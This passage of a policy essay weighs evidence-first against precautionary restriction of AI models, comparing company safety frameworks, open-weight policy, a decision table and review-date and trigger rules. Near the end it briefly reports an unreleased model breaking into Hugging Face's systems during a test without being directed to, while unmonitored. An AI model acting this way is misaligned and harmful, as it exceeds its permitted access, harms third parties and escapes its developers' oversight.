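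American guidance puts more emphasis on the attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a voluntary guide, asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and then to test whether the model would help them. Abbate and Lekas, commenting on the first draft for a software trade association, noted that it listed the difficulty of profiling malicious actors among the main challenges. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for an incident reporting system to track misuse after release. The government seems to have left the guide unfinished. Comments closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the agency as processing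 them at the end of that year.

| Rules | What the model can do | Who might misuse it | Observed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trigger | Named in some thresholds | Helps to describe existing risks |
| Anthropic | Trigger | Named in the weapons thresholds | Helps to assess safeguards |
| Google | Trigger | Named in the weapons thresholds | Can make safeguards stronger or weaker |
| EU code | Main trigger | Part of the risk analysis | Part of the risk analysis |
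| US draft guide | Tested against each threat | Starting point | Monitored after release |

The three companies also measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its threshold on new kinds of weapons, with the best models of 2023. The break-even formula instead uses the best tool an attacker could use today. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before. Each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but measuring against a fixed baseline shows that together they have added five points. However, if only the fifth company restricts its model, a novice's chance falls by only one point, because attackers can use the fourth company's model instead.

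Both comparisons are therefore necessary, and two of the companies have rules for combining them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other models are just as risky.

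### The 2024 decision on open-weight models

In 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting these models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if the risks grew.

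President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's *AI Action Plan* that July encouraged developers to release open-weight models. It also asked government testers to evaluate the most capable AI systems for national security risks. Most new legal duties have come from outside the federal government. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all built on the companies' safety frameworks. The federal government has since moved much faster against a closed model, Fable 5, which its export order took offline before officials had published any evidence.

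The NTIA's decision was reasonable in 2024, when the available models had shown little uplift in the most dangerous areas. But if the government waits to act until monitors find serious misuse of an open-weight model, people will already have copies of that model, even if the government restricts the next one.

### The case for evidence first

The best-developed method on this side is the marginal risk framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It has six steps:

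1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the remaining uncertainty and the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. For fake sexual images, they found a real added risk, because open-weight models made the images much easier to produce and existing defenses were poor. For finding flaws in software, they judged the added risk to be low at the time, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. Mythos Preview's capabilities have made that second conclusion out of date, but someone repeating the steps today would notice the change. They also concluded that existing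 research was too incomplete to measure the added risk of open-weight models in general.

The fifth step matters to the break-even calculation because waiting for evidence does more harm when people can't easily repair the damage or block the next attack. If they can, a developer can reasonably wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that the best defenses are usually outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. An email filter has more information, including the sender, the links and the thousands of identical copies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue more generally for resilience, meaning defenses that limit the damage whichever tool the attacker used. They warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and could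 make society more fragile.

The evidence on fraud supports their argument, since a developer can hardly block the fluent text that criminals want, and an email filter still works when an attacker switches models. But the argument doesn't apply equally to every harm. A request for a fake nude of a classmate is harmful in itself, so the model is a sensible place to stop it. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers buy, but one missed order could do far more harm than one missed phishing email.

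Those who want evidence first also point out that restrictions can be hard to undo. Companies build products around them, officials get jobs enforcing them, and with a safeguard in place, it is hard to show that little misuse would occur without it. Lifting a mistaken block also doesn't restore the year of work that a biologist may have lost because of it.

### The case against waiting

The best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete comes from environmental law. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a mild form of the **precautionary principle**. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists and activists set out a stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity.

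The mild form lets an AI developer restrict a model because of a plausible estimate of uplift, even with no known attackers. The strong form would require the developer to prove the model safe before release, and by the rule of three, even a long period without misuse cannot prove that the risk is zero. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, since regulation creates dangers of its own. For example, a block that delays a vaccine or a security patch could also lead to deaths. This is a convincing objection to the strong form but not to the mild one, which covers only cost-effective measures and so excludes any whose risks outweigh their benefits.

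OpenAI took on the burden of proof in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few weeks of caution gave the company time to confirm its suspicion, and it did not need to know how many attackers wanted the model's help to do so.

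The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the **evidence dilemma**. Policymakers who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm from AI may come first. Fast progress in AI makes this worse because good studies take time. By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial with novices, developers had replaced the models it tested with better ones.

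In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence is less neutral than it sounds. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and AI companies control much of the data and fund much of the research. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and list 15 ways to do so, including incident reports and independent risk assessments.

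The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to cancer, and the companies were disputing that evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI models lead to biological attacks. AI developers' interests are also more mixed than the tobacco companies' were, since some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies selling it. But Casper and colleagues are right that a company should not be able to demand proof of misuse from critics while holding the only records of it. Kapoor and colleagues need the same records to complete their fourth step, so the two sides disagree less about collecting evidence than about what to do until it is available.

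### When a mistake cannot be undone

Both sides worry about irreversible mistakes, but releasing a model's weights is harder to undo than restricting the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will stay useful for five years and bring legitimate users $500 million of benefit a year, but has a 10 percent chance of also helping attackers do $2 billion of harm a year. Suppose too that one year of research, or one year of watching users, would reveal whether it helps attackers.

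| Choice | Net benefit if the model is harmless | Net benefit if it helps attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | $2.5 billion | −$7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Study it for a year, then release the weights if harmless | $2 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion |
| Wait a year without studying it, then release the weights | $2 billion | −$6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Offer it on the developer's servers, and withdraw it after a year if harmful | $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

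Releasing the weights at once looks worthwhile on average, but studying the model first is better because the developer can still decide not to release them. Delaying without doing research is the worst of the four options. The best is for the developer to run the model on its own servers and watch what happens, which is close to what people who want evidence of misuse before a restriction favor.

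That last result holds only if the harm in the first year is bearable. If the first successful attack might kill thousands of people, the developer cannot wait for it as evidence and has to rely on experiments with volunteers before release. Withholding the weights also achieves less if another company is about to release an equally capable open-weight model.

### Rules that could satisfy both sides

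**Temporary restrictions with a review date** let a government or developer act on an early guess without treating it as permanent. In its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission advised regulators to review precautionary measures as the science develops, and to say who has to produce the missing evidence. The EU took this approach in 2013, when it restricted three insecticides that scientists suspected of harming bees and planned a review within two years. The EU's food safety agency did not finish its review until 2018, when it confirmed the danger. The EU then banned all outdoor use.

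Review dates can also become a formality. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks and set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. A review has more force if renewing the restriction requires new evidence.

AI rules contain reviews but few deadlines after which a restriction expires. Google reviews its framework at least once a year. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and must explain in it whether the models' benefits justify the risks. Neither company's policy makes a particular block expire. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing, but a ban stays in force if the Commission does nothing.

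**A duty to publish misuse rates** would give both sides better evidence. None of the rules in the table above requires a developer to publish the share of its users or conversations involved in misuse. California's SB-53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which produces a count of incidents but not the total number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate.

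Social media companies have shown that the rate of misuse can be estimated. In 2020, Facebook began to estimate how often its users saw hate speech by having reviewers label a sample of the content people viewed. Its first estimate was 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. An AI developer could publish its misuse rate and false-positive rate for each restricted subject.

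Such a duty could reward companies for poor detection, since a developer that detects less misuse would report less. The rate is therefore useful only if outside testers also estimate what share of attackers the developer detects. Even an accurate rate would do little to settle disputes about biological weapons, because those disputes depend mostly on uplift.

**Triggers agreed in advance** are the intermediate rule that AI companies have tried most. When OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, it recalled that it had prepared stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the "High" threshold in biology. Astra was a harder test because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached "Critical" until it had specified safeguards that would meet the "Critical" standard.

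The trigger did change what OpenAI did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also added monitoring that increases computing costs by about 20 percent. But at the same time OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, saying that it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after confirming that the model was at the "Critical" level, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Those protections may well have been good enough, but OpenAI itself set the standard they had to meet. In 2025, ailabwatch had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework hardly specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

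Restricting a model based on its abilities also fails if the developer misjudges those abilities. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, though it had not been told to target the company. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic loosened its commitment more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has said that it cannot commit on its own to the protections it recommends. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied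 on when making important decisions. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the competition it describes was foreseeable when it made the promise. A company's own trigger is least reliable when keeping to it would most disadvantage the company, so a trigger that has to survive competition needs the backing of a government or an industry-wide agreement.

Most of these triggers are for tightening a company's safeguards, and people who want evidence before a restriction would also want to know when the company will relax them. A fall in misuse doesn't work as the condition for relaxing them because of the masking effect. If a restriction succeeded, misuse would fall, the company would lift the restriction, and the attackers would come back.

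The condition for lifting a restriction should instead be something the restriction cannot change by itself. For fraud, the condition could be that an equally good open-weight model is released and fraudsters use it just as successfully. For Fable's biology block, Anthropic could commit to lifting the restriction for professional researchers if an outside trial found that trained biologists did no better with unrestricted Fable than with Opus 5. Anthropic would have to set the size of the trial and the smallest difference that counts before anyone saw the results.
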